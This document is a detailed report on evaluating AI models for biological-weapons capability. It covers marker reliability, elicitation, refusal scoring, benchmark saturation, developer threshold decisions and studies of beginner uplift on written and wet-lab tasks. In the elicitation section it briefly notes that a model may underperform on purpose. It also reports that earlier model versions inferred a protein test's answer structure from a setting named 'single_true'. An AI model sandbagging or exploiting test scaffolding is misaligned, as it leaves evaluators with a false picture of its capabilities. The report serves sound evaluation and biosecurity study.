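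To check the marker, experts grade a sample of the same answers. The institute measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The measure can penalize confusing "correct" with "incorrect" more than confusing "correct" with "partly correct". The institute's finished question sets typically reach 0.75 to 0.90, depending on who or what wrote the answers.

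These values are good but still allow a fair number of errors. In the simplest case, with two grades and half the answers correct, two markers would disagree by chance about 50% of the time. An alpha of 0.75 then means the AI marker and the expert disagree on about one answer in eight, and 0.90 means one in 20. Some of those disagreements will be the expert's mistakes.

Random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of answers, but a lenient or harsh marker shifts the score. Suppose a marker passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 5% of right ones. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly will score 35.5%, and one that answers 80% correctly will score 78%. A poor marker can therefore narrow the gap between models, just as clues in the options do.

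A marker that worked well on one model's answers may also do badly on another's. When the institute tests a much stronger model or one from a new family, it usually has experts grade 50 of its answers for each question set. This check catches serious failures but can miss small ones. If the marker and the experts disagree on 10% of 50 answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 18%. The institute found no sign that its markers favoured their own answers.

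Other groups' results are more mixed. RAND, a US research organisation, reports average errors of 9 to 25 percentage points for its automated markers. The best did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, using a tiny fraction of the time and money. An error of 9 points might be acceptable when two models' scores are far apart, but an error of 25 could easily change a decision about whether a model has passed a threshold. Persaud and colleagues found early signs that their automated markers match experts at grading whole laboratory protocols, but say a more rigorous study is needed. They single out the order of steps as hard to capture in a marking guide.

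### What the institute has done since

AISI has continued to use open-ended questions, in two private sets on chemistry and biology that cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. AISI gives the expert baselines as 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models first reached the expert baseline in 2024, and by the end of 2025, AISI was reporting that they exceeded it by up to 60%. The questions have no answer options that could give clues, so these scores are better evidence of knowledge than a similar lead on WMDP would be, provided the marking is sound.

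The AI Security Institute's *Science of Evaluations* page lists a statistical method from July 2025 that estimates how reliable an automated marker is while answering the main research question. Evaluators can then account for the marker's errors when comparing models, instead of checking the marker once and treating its grades as correct. A newer tool from the institute, optstop, adjusts the amount of testing instead of always collecting five answers per question. It continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

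Neither improvement makes a short question more like a real project. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe the institute's work on longer tasks for testing how well models assist scientists. They say that automated question sets are easy to deploy but can be hard to interpret, whether the questions are multiple choice or short and open-ended.

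## What a low score rules out and what a high score shows

Developers have mostly used these tests to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, Lawrence Chan of METR describes companies as implicitly relying on low scores to justify their releases. The reasoning is that a model that can't pass a biology test can hardly help someone make a biological weapon. This is often a good argument, but a high score is much weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety, and most leading models now score high.

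### The rule-out argument

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To give dangerous help, a model needs certain knowledge.
2. The test's questions are a fair sample of that knowledge.
3. The evaluators brought out the model's best performance.
4. The model scored low.
5. Therefore, the model cannot give dangerous help.

Only the fourth premise comes from the test itself, and even that depends on how the evaluators count refusals.

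### Missing facts and missing topics

The first premise is true of almost any hazardous task, but the model doesn't need to have memorised the required knowledge. A model that fails a test from memory may still be able to do the task if it can look up what it needs.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares how its new coding model and three others scored with and without a search tool on LitQA2, a part of LAB-Bench in which each question usually depends on one particular scientific paper. The tool raised scores dramatically, and LitQA2 was the only LAB-Bench task in the report on which any model matched or beat human experts. Meta had made the search easier by loading the tool with every paper in the question set. Still, a developer who tested the models only from memory would have ruled out an ability that a search tool can supply.

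Meta also warns that good tools can hide differences between models. An evaluator trying to rule out an ability should give the model tools, but one comparing models may also need to test them without tools.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models on six parts of LAB-Bench. Four of those parts were designed for models with tools, but the lab ran them without any and asks readers to interpret the results with caution. Low scores on those four parts are weak evidence that a model lacks the skills they test.

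The second premise fails when the test leaves out something an attacker would need. Shanghai AI Lab measured scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but not autonomous research or the use of specialised biological software, because no standard tests for them existed. Meta says its cyber tests under-represent cloud systems and long, multi-stage attacks. Reflection ran only the 107 text questions from the second virology test, so a low score there would not have shown whether Beam could interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

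A low average score can also hide a strength in one area. Someone who already has most of the necessary skills may need help with only one step, and a model that scores 30% overall could be excellent at that step.

### Getting a model's best performance

Small choices by the evaluator can move a score across an important line. Meta tried six different system prompts (standing instructions that come before the question) on its new model, with these results:

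| Test | Worst prompt | Best prompt | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 20.2% | 24.0% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 28.9% | 34.0% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 28.8% | 32.3% | 33% |

On two of the three tests, the prompt alone determined whether the model seemed better or worse than the experts. Some of the difference between prompts may be chance, since two of the sets have only about 100 questions. The best prompts were also hard to guess. Leaving the prompt out, or telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, worked better than asking it to act as a panel of three world-renowned experts.

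A much stronger method is further training, which can remove a model's refusals or improve its skills. Meta left this out because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, which is a big assumption for a model whose weights anyone can download. Meta says it intends to explore such training in future. OpenAI calls its own results for GPT-6 Astra a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out more capability.

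Sometimes the marking software causes a low score. The software Reflection used instructs models to reply in a format that contains a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the dollar sign into their answers, and the software treated those answers as missing. Reflection noticed and corrected this, but an evaluator who didn't would have mistaken the formatting problem for a lack of knowledge.

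A score can be too low to be believable. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0% on a protein test that OpenAI is now retiring, in which exactly one of five candidates was right. Picking one candidate at random each time would give a score of about 20%, so the zero probably has more to do with how the model approached the task than with what it knew. The model wasn't told how many candidates were right, though some earlier versions worked it out from the name of a setting, which included "single_true".

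A model may also underperform on purpose.

Outsiders can rarely check how hard a developer tried. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares three reports from spring 2025 with a checklist of what developers should disclose. For one test of protocol troubleshooting, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. The best result for any test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and the best in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19.

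### Refusals

Because refusals can hide what a model knows, OpenAI reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, one that counts refusals as wrong and one that counts them as right:

| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals right | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
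| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Refusals change the verdict only on the tacit knowledge test, a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions. The two scores correspond to about 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. The model would have needed 10 of those 16 right to reach the 80% threshold. It correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it attempted, so it probably knew enough to pass, unless the questions it refused were much harder than the rest.

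Counting refusals as correct answers gives an upper limit on what the model knows. This limit is useful when refusals are rare, but a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI says that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests. It attributes some very large jumps in the scores mostly to safety training rather than to new abilities. A developer who reported only scores that count refusals as correct could make a more cautious model look more dangerous.

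Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse is a better solution. Anthropic took several of its scores for Claude Mythos 5.1 from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safety training, though even that version occasionally refused or did poorly on sensitive biology tasks. SecureBio ran the tests for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* with OpenAI's biological content filters off. With the filters on, the scores would partly have reflected the filters rather than the model's abilities.

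Reflection counted Beam's refusals as wrong answers on three of its four biology question sets. On the fourth, World-Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and excluding refusals raises its score from 37.9% to 39.8%. If Beam refused about as often on the other three, its scores there are only slightly too low. It may have refused more often on the questions about dangerous pathogens, but *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no figure for that.

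### Why a high score proves less

If a test is well made and the evaluators make no mistakes, a low score lowers the estimated risk much more than a high score raises it. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

Call a model "capable" if it could give dangerous help. The probability that a model with a high score is capable is

P(capable | high) = P(high | capable) × P(capable) / P(high).

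Here are some invented numbers. Before the test, the evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that the model is capable. A capable model would score low only 5% of the time, perhaps because of a fault in the test. A model that isn't capable would score low 60% of the time and high the other 40%, because many models know their virology without being able to guide anyone through a project. Among 10,000 such models, the results would be:

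| | Low score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Not capable | 5,700 | 3,800 | 9,500 |

Of the 5,725 models with low scores, 25 are capable, so a low score reduces the probability that a model is capable from 5% to about 0.4%, a more than tenfold drop. Of the 4,275 with high scores, 475 are capable, so a high score only roughly doubles the probability, to about 11%.

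Weak elicitation can remove most of the reassurance that a low score provides. If poor prompts or refusals made capable models score low 40% of the time instead of 5%, a low score would leave the probability that the model is capable at 3.4%, not much below its starting value.

Passing several tests is stronger evidence than passing one, but usually by less than it seems. OpenAI runs four tests for its lower biological threshold. If four tests each had the error rates above and gave independent evidence, four high scores would raise the probability from 5% to about 63%. But a model that knows a lot of biology will tend to do well on all of them, whether or not it could guide a beginner. If all four tests measured exactly the same thing, the probability would be 11%, the same as after one high score.

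Nobody knows the real error rates, because nobody has a set of models already known to have or lack the dangerous capabilities. But Meta's cyber results do show that models can answer questions well and still fail at attacks. The four models got between 61% and 71% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions right, but none fully broke into any of ten practice machines, even though Meta supplied the result of any step they failed. All four are much weaker than the best current models.

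### Saturated tests

As models improve, the test can stop providing evidence about whether a model is capable. If models that aren't capable also score high 95% of the time, a high score is equally likely from either group, so the probability that a model is capable stays at 5%. A low score doesn't help either, because it is equally rare in both groups.

Many biology tests were close to this point by 2025. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight tests, ten times each. Over that period, the best score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold. Several models matched or beat experts on other hard tests, including the biology parts of WMDP and GPQA. Asking models to reason step by step made little difference, though the extended reasoning built into newer models typically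 helped.

Scores on three of the tests, including WMDP's biology questions, levelled off well below 100%. Justen takes this as a sign of saturation and of errors in the tests. If one in ten answers in the key is wrong, a model with perfect knowledge will score about 90%, and could score higher only by matching the wrong answers. A score of 87% may therefore leave little room for real improvement.

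New tests have not stayed hard for long. Two months after LAB-Bench came out, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on the benchmark's protocol questions, close to the experts' 79%. Transformer also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who predicted that the argument that models are safe because they lack dangerous capabilities would fail within a year.

Ho and Berg reviewed the model reports of eight companies for Epoch AI and found that question sets made up 40% to 80% of the biological tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Saturation therefore weakens a large part of each of these three companies' cases. Google DeepMind relied on question sets most and had the least other evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists three public question sets and qualitative assessments by experts for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For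 four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek), Ho and Berg found no published information about biological tests.

Two of the three most common public tests, LAB-Bench and WMDP, were already largely saturated. Ho and Berg consider a low score on such tests a good sign but call a high score "highly ambiguous". They conclude that the tests made it plausible that models could help amateurs make biological weapons, but did not provide strong evidence for this.

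### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced this ambiguity when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, had stayed below even Anthropic's most conservative biological thresholds. Opus 4 had improved so much that Anthropic said "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The company applied the safeguards as a provisional precaution and did not claim to have shown that the model was dangerous.

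This can be the right decision even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose the safeguards cost C and would prevent a harm of size H. They are worth having if the probability that the model is capable exceeds C/H, which is 1% if the harm is a hundred times as large as the cost. With the invented numbers above, a model with a high score has an 11% chance of being capable and an untested model has a 5% chance, so both need the safeguards. Only a low score, which reduces the chance to 0.4%, would change the decision. When the possible harm is this large, the test is useful mainly for identifying models that don't need safeguards, and a saturated test can no longer do that.

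Ho and Berg think Anthropic was largely justified. But safeguards also get in the way of legitimate scientists, and a company that can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one will apply them to both. Companies may also find it hard to justify even more drastic steps, such as delaying a release, only because they couldn't rule out a danger.

### Harder tests

In 2024, before most of the tests had saturated, Righetti observed that they all share a limitation. A model that fails is probably safe, but when a model passes, people can still argue that the test was too easy. Companies then write a somewhat harder test, and the same argument follows when a model passes that one. Models might therefore pass every available test while decision-makers still consider the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

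He proposed working backwards from a test that would convince sceptics. His example is a large trial in which beginners try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, a basic laboratory and perhaps three months. People would agree in advance on what result would justify costly action. The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues was a step in this direction, though its tasks were much more limited.

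Agreeing in advance is the most useful part of the proposal, because it stops people from dismissing a test after a model passes, but it is also the hardest. Righetti acknowledges that people could disagree about who counts as a beginner and about whether the threshold for alarm should be a 5% or a 50% success rate. It is also unclear what to do if both groups often succeed, which would be terrible news about the risk of biological attacks but would give little reason to restrict AI models in particular.

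### Getting more from saturated tests

Another response is to look at how models reach their answers as well as whether the answers are right. Two bakers may both conclude that hot milk killed the yeast, one straight away and the other only after suspecting the flour, the salt and the oven. They would get the same mark, but most people would trust the first baker with a harder problem.

Researchers from LASR Labs, AISI and other groups tested this idea in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), using tests of science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. They simulated saturation with older results:

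1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next.
2. They treated a question as saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group had all answered it correctly.
3. They gave a judge model pairs of transcripts (the full records of how two models worked) from saturated questions that both had answered correctly, and used its comparisons to estimate each new model's ability.
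4. They checked these estimates against the new models' results on the remaining, harder questions.

They measured ability with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one unit more of ability raises this to 73%.

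The estimates for 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026 had an average squared error of 0.26, so they were typically off by about half a unit. With only the saturated scores, the researchers could do no better than assume that each new model was as able as the average earlier one, which made the average squared error 5.3 times as large. Simpler methods, such as measuring the length and style of answers or having the judge rate one transcript at a time, did not do significantly better than this assumption.

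Transcripts of correct answers contain useful information, but the method is not yet reliable enough for safety decisions. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the simple assumption in four of the ten periods the researchers tried. When based on models from late 2024, it also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. That failure is serious because evaluators most need a warning when a new type of model appears, and an underestimate could lead them to release a dangerous one. Outsiders may also lack the records they need, because many companies don't release their models' reasoning. Without it, the error was three to four times as large in science, coding and cybersecurity. Even a perfect prediction would only show how a model would do on harder questions, which is far from showing that it could help someone cause harm.

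Saturated scores can also be useful. Ho and Berg mention the possibility that the tests were accurate all along, and that some amateurs were becoming able to develop biological weapons with AI. They don't endorse this, but they treat a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test as some evidence of risk. People who designed a test because they thought it captured a real obstacle should raise their estimate of the risk at least a little when models pass it.

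A test that is saturated for the strongest models may still work for weaker ones. Meta's coding model scored about 24% on the text-only virology questions, close to the experts' 22%, while the best of the three comparison models scored about 41%. A developer deciding whether to publish a small model's weights can use such a test to show that the model is well behind the strongest ones.

### How developers used question sets in 2026

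For the strongest models, developers have largely stopped using question sets to rule out help with known biological weapons. In OpenAI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, the model passed three of the four thresholds in the table above. OpenAI treats it as "High" risk in biology as a precaution, but says laboratory trials might eventually change this conclusion. OpenAI thinks two of the tests, the tacit knowledge set and TroubleshootingBench, may be saturated and is considering retiring them, even though Astra scored only 48% on TroubleshootingBench, or 63% with refusals counted as right.

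Astra failed the fourth test, the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, no matter how OpenAI counted the refusals. If any dangerous model would pass ProtocolQA, this failure alone would have cleared Astra. OpenAI rightly didn't draw that conclusion, since Astra did so well on the other three tests of similar skills. This also means a low score on ProtocolQA should not have been enough to clear earlier models.

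In February 2026, Anthropic also changed its policy to put less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's assessment therefore focuses on a higher threshold, whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

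Anthropic's report still includes the virology test, but its conclusions depend little on the result. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI uses a threshold of 31% for the same test, roughly what the top fifth of experts achieve. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, so it passes whichever threshold is used.

Small differences between these scores mean little. When Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful. It also warns that its automated tests are time-limited and designed to bring out particular skills, so they may miss risks from general improvements that make biological research more productive. It calls the tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging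 the risk and also relies on experts who probe the model.

OpenAI still uses low scores to rule out higher levels of dangerous capability, but on different tests. It now uses four tasks in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, mostly unpublished ones. Astra scored below the threshold on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as "Critical" in biology. The answers to these tasks are harder to look up or memorise than the answers to written questions. But OpenAI admits that it was difficult to set thresholds for the three newest tasks, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. If those thresholds are too high, a score below them is weaker evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability.

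Developers of models with public weights use question sets mainly to argue, as described earlier, that a new model adds little to the risk from models anyone can already download. On this basis, Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited" even though Beam scored well above the expert figures on all four biology question sets. Reflection also cites its agentic tests, a small trial with human participants, and real-world barriers unrelated to the model. It acknowledges that the question sets don't show whether a model can improve a person's performance.

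Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable for a single release, but it can conceal a large increase over time. If each new open model scores three points higher than the last and every developer calls that immaterial, ten releases will add thirty points without anyone reporting a higher risk. To notice the increase, someone would have to compare new models with a fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2024.

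Saturation also makes the comparison less reliable. When every model scores near the top of a test, a much more capable model will get about the same score as the rest, and its developer can truthfully report that it did no better. Tests on which models score well below the maximum are much more useful for this comparison. On BioLP-Bench, for example, the four models in Meta's report scored between 12.5% and 25%, so a much stronger model would have stood out.

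## Whether good answers become success in practice

Even when a model can answer questions on a subject well, its user may not know what to ask and must still act on the answers, often through physical work. Two studies from February 2026 tested these steps with beginners and largely the same 2025 models. In one, beginners with AI did far better on biology test questions than those without it. In the other, beginners worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and AI made no measurable difference to how many finished the main tasks.

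### Beginners answering test questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The team came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. Most of the sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, appear in earlier sections.

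Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects like English, film and psychology, worked through the six sets of written questions over two months. They alternated between answering with AI and without it, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people, with science or engineering backgrounds and programming skills, took the coding tasks and one long design task. Each of them usually did a single task, either with AI or without. Those working with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those working without AI had ordinary web search with the AI summaries turned off.

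The headline result is that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This seems to be a ratio of odds rather than of accuracy. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times, while the odds rose roughly fourfold.

On the virology test, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Part of this more than fivefold increase comes from the all-or-nothing scoring of multi-select questions. If each question has seven statements and errors are independent, as assumed earlier, the two scores would correspond to judging about 65% and 83% of statements correctly. That is still a big improvement, since guessing would get 50%.

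Beginners with AI also beat the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert baseline. On the human pathogen test, they scored 41.3% and the experts 31.0%. The exception was molecular biology, where the experts scored 32.5% and the beginners 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had up to an hour and a half on these tests. The extra time can't explain the whole difference, because beginners without AI had it too and did badly.

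On many sets, the models did better without the beginners. In molecular biology, the models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of beginners who used them. On LAB-Bench, the models alone scored 60.5%, and beginners using them scored 42.2%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but a beginner who overrules a model often replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, beginners with AI did better than the best model alone, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1%. In general, though, a model's own score looks like a poor estimate of how well a beginner can do with its help.

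The long design task was the only set on which AI did not raise scores. Participants with AI averaged 53.4% and those without averaged 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. The task took up to 13 hours and had six successive parts, making it the study's closest match to a real project. But everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, so the researchers think the task tested reading rather than searching. If they are right, much of AI's benefit on the other sets may have come from helping people find the right information. The evidence is weak because only about 15 people did the task and their instructions accidentally left out a required section.

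The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people supplied all the written answers, so a few unusually good or bad AI users could have shifted the results. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most beginners lack. A few found LAB-Bench questions online. The researchers also could not rule out that people in the comparison condition secretly used AI, which would make the measured gain too small. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from participants' written comments, so anyone who had trouble but didn't mention it would count as having had none.

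Most of the tasks tested participants on the kind of question that developers put to models. The gain is good evidence that a beginner can get useful answers from a model, but it can't show whether the beginner could use them in a laboratory, which the researchers call an urgent open question.

### Beginners in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested that step directly in the wet-lab trial mentioned earlier. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran it, gave 77 people access to the internet and AI, and 76 people access to the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, half of them from biology-related fields, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but they had to find a protocol themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The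 staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

There were five tasks, all with low-risk materials. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production made up the core workflow:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
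| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row represents four people with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

The strongest evidence for a real effect comes from cell culture. People with AI succeeded more often, and about six days sooner. The P value for the success rate was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. But the researchers tested four tasks without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one of four independent tests would give a P value this low. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider: 79.7% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). But leaving out the others makes the groups less comparable, because AI may have affected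 who gave up.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The most likely interpretation is that AI helps modestly, though the data are also compatible with no benefit.

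The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who drops out at the second step of a task is missing from all the later ones, so an early lead tends to persist. In molecular cloning, the group with AI lost its lead at the last step.

The trial also illustrates the problem, discussed earlier, with multiplying average success rates. In the internet group, 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, which was open only to people who could already keep cells alive. If these successes were independent, about 2% of the group, or fewer than two people, would have completed the core workflow. Five people completed it, because the same people tended to succeed at every task. Ability also mattered in cell culture, where scoring one standard deviation higher on a test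 of non-verbal reasoning was associated with 1.9 times the odds of success, compared with about 1.8 times for having AI.

### How both results can be right

The expert who writes a question has already picked out the relevant details. In the laboratory, a beginner whose cells were dying had to notice the problem and then describe it well enough for a model to help. Early mistakes could also spoil later work.

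The headline numbers also make the gap between the studies look larger than it is. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a 100% success rate would have been at most 1.8 times as high. Odds ratios give a fairer comparison. They are about 1.8 for cell culture and 4.16 for the computer tasks, so the laboratory effect is still clearly smaller.

Time might explain some of the rest. People in the laboratory had 156 hours, long enough to find a good video or a clear protocol without AI, while the beginners in the first study had an hour or two for most questions. The faster progress in cell culture fits this explanation. But beginners without AI in the first study improved little as they worked, so extra hours with a search engine may not have helped them much.

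*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. This is probably true, but two studies with different participants, tasks and scoring can't show how much of the difference comes from the laboratory work itself. A better test would have the same people answer written questions about cell culture and then carry it out, but nobody seems to have published one.

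### What held the beginners back

A lack of manual skill seems to explain only part of the low success rates. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and keeping a sample sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy may be easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. But cell culture depends heavily on this kind of tacit knowledge, and 55% of beginners succeeded at it with only the internet. The researchers had expected it to be much harder. The low success rates were in the other tasks, and in cloning, at least, a lot went wrong before the hands-on work began.

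Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the notebooks and AI conversations of the people with AI. They work with SecureBio and RAND. They looked at an early part of the cloning task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable way to join them. This is a problem for a computer and needs no manual skill at all. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the right ones. Many of them had in fact asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones:

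| What people with AI did in their last attempt at cloning | Number |
|---|---|
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, and failed | 17 |
| Used the right pieces and method, and succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people who had a chance of succeeding, 41% did. Dividing by the original 56 instead would give 21%, which makes the practical work look much harder. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished the task, or 32% of the whole AI group. That would have been a substantial uplift over the internet group's 18%. But 32% is an upper estimate, because people who chose well were probably better at the laboratory work too. The figures also cover only the group with AI, so they don't show whether people without it made the same mistakes.

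Hong and colleagues picked these models partly because they scored well on test questions about cloning, yet the models often gave beginners wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than 2026 models do. Beginners are likely to write such prompts, but question sets rarely include them. Test-writers could cover this weakness with little extra work by asking the same questions in the words of someone who doesn't know the subject.

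Participants may also have used the models badly. Righetti notes in his post for METR that 40% of people with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a failed experiment. That figure excludes images sent to Claude, which the researchers couldn't count. It is also unclear whether more images would have helped, since people who uploaded more did no better at cell culture. People who used AI more heavily did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because people who were struggling may have used the models more.

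Low statistical power was certainly a problem in the trial. There were only nine successes in total, so AI could have cut the success rate on the core workflow to a quarter of the rate without it, or multiplied it by 2.6, and the trial could still have produced this result. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 forecasters and specialists before the results came out. The predicted success rates were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The trial clearly contradicts the 27% figure, but it doesn't rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25 between the groups, even though many people took the result as evidence against large uplift.

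The trial also lasted only 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, while someone determined to cause harm could keep trying for a year. The group with AI got further through most tasks, so with more time it might have completed more of them. This assumes that the last steps are no harder than the earlier ones, which the cloning result gives a reason to doubt.

The age of the models may matter most for anyone using the trial's results today. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and expect that future trials could show greater uplift. But they only compared models' advice and did not test newer models with a new group of beginners. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its method, but no repeat with newer models seems to have appeared as of early December 2026.

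Bad advice and low statistical power are the best-supported of these explanations. Manual skill surely plays some part, but the trial supports it less than the headline result suggests. Developers should be cautious about citing the trial to show that a 2026 model is safe, because better models could remove much of the bad advice, and a larger trial might have detected an effect even in 2025.

### The sceptics' case

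Some researchers doubt that better answers would lead to more attacks, even if beginners could use them well. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that the evidence at the time did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Several of them work for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral, though others are at universities and research institutes.

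In an early exercise, a few small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack, and the organisers concluded that AI could make dangerous agents widely accessible. The exercise had no comparison group with only the internet, so nobody could tell what the chatbots had added. RAND included that comparison in a 2024 planning exercise with 45 participants, and teams with AI did not produce significantly better plans. OpenAI ran a similar study with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students and also found no significant uplift.

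These were fair criticisms, but the same standards apply to the studies that found no significant uplift. In a small study, that result may only mean that the sample was too small to detect an effect. Those studies also tested models far weaker than current ones. Two years after RAND's exercise, Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on computer tasks when they compared model access with internet access alone. The tasks differed from RAND's, so better models are only one possible reason for the different result.

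Peppin and colleagues also argue that information is only one early part of what an attacker needs. The attacker would still have to obtain equipment and materials, acquire laboratory skills, make the agent and release it. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. A question set doesn't test most of this, and neither did the wet-lab trial, which supplied a ready laboratory and materials, split the workflow into separate tasks and didn't require participants to hide what they were doing.

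The practical barriers are a strong reason to think that the absolute risk from any one beginner is low, but a weaker reason to dismiss uplift. Suppose 5% of would-be attackers could work out a sound plan, and 1% of people with a sound plan could carry it out. The chance of success is then 0.05%. If AI raises the first figure to 17% and leaves the practical barriers unchanged, the chance of success rises to 0.17%, which is still small but more than three times as high.

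The sceptics can reply that the people who need AI to make a plan are probably the same people who would fail in the laboratory. If so, giving more people plans would hardly increase the number of successes. The wet-lab trial partly fits this argument, since successes were concentrated among a few capable people, and participants with AI got further but didn't finish more often. But some participants with AI failed because of wrong advice, and better models could fix that even if people's laboratory skills didn't improve.

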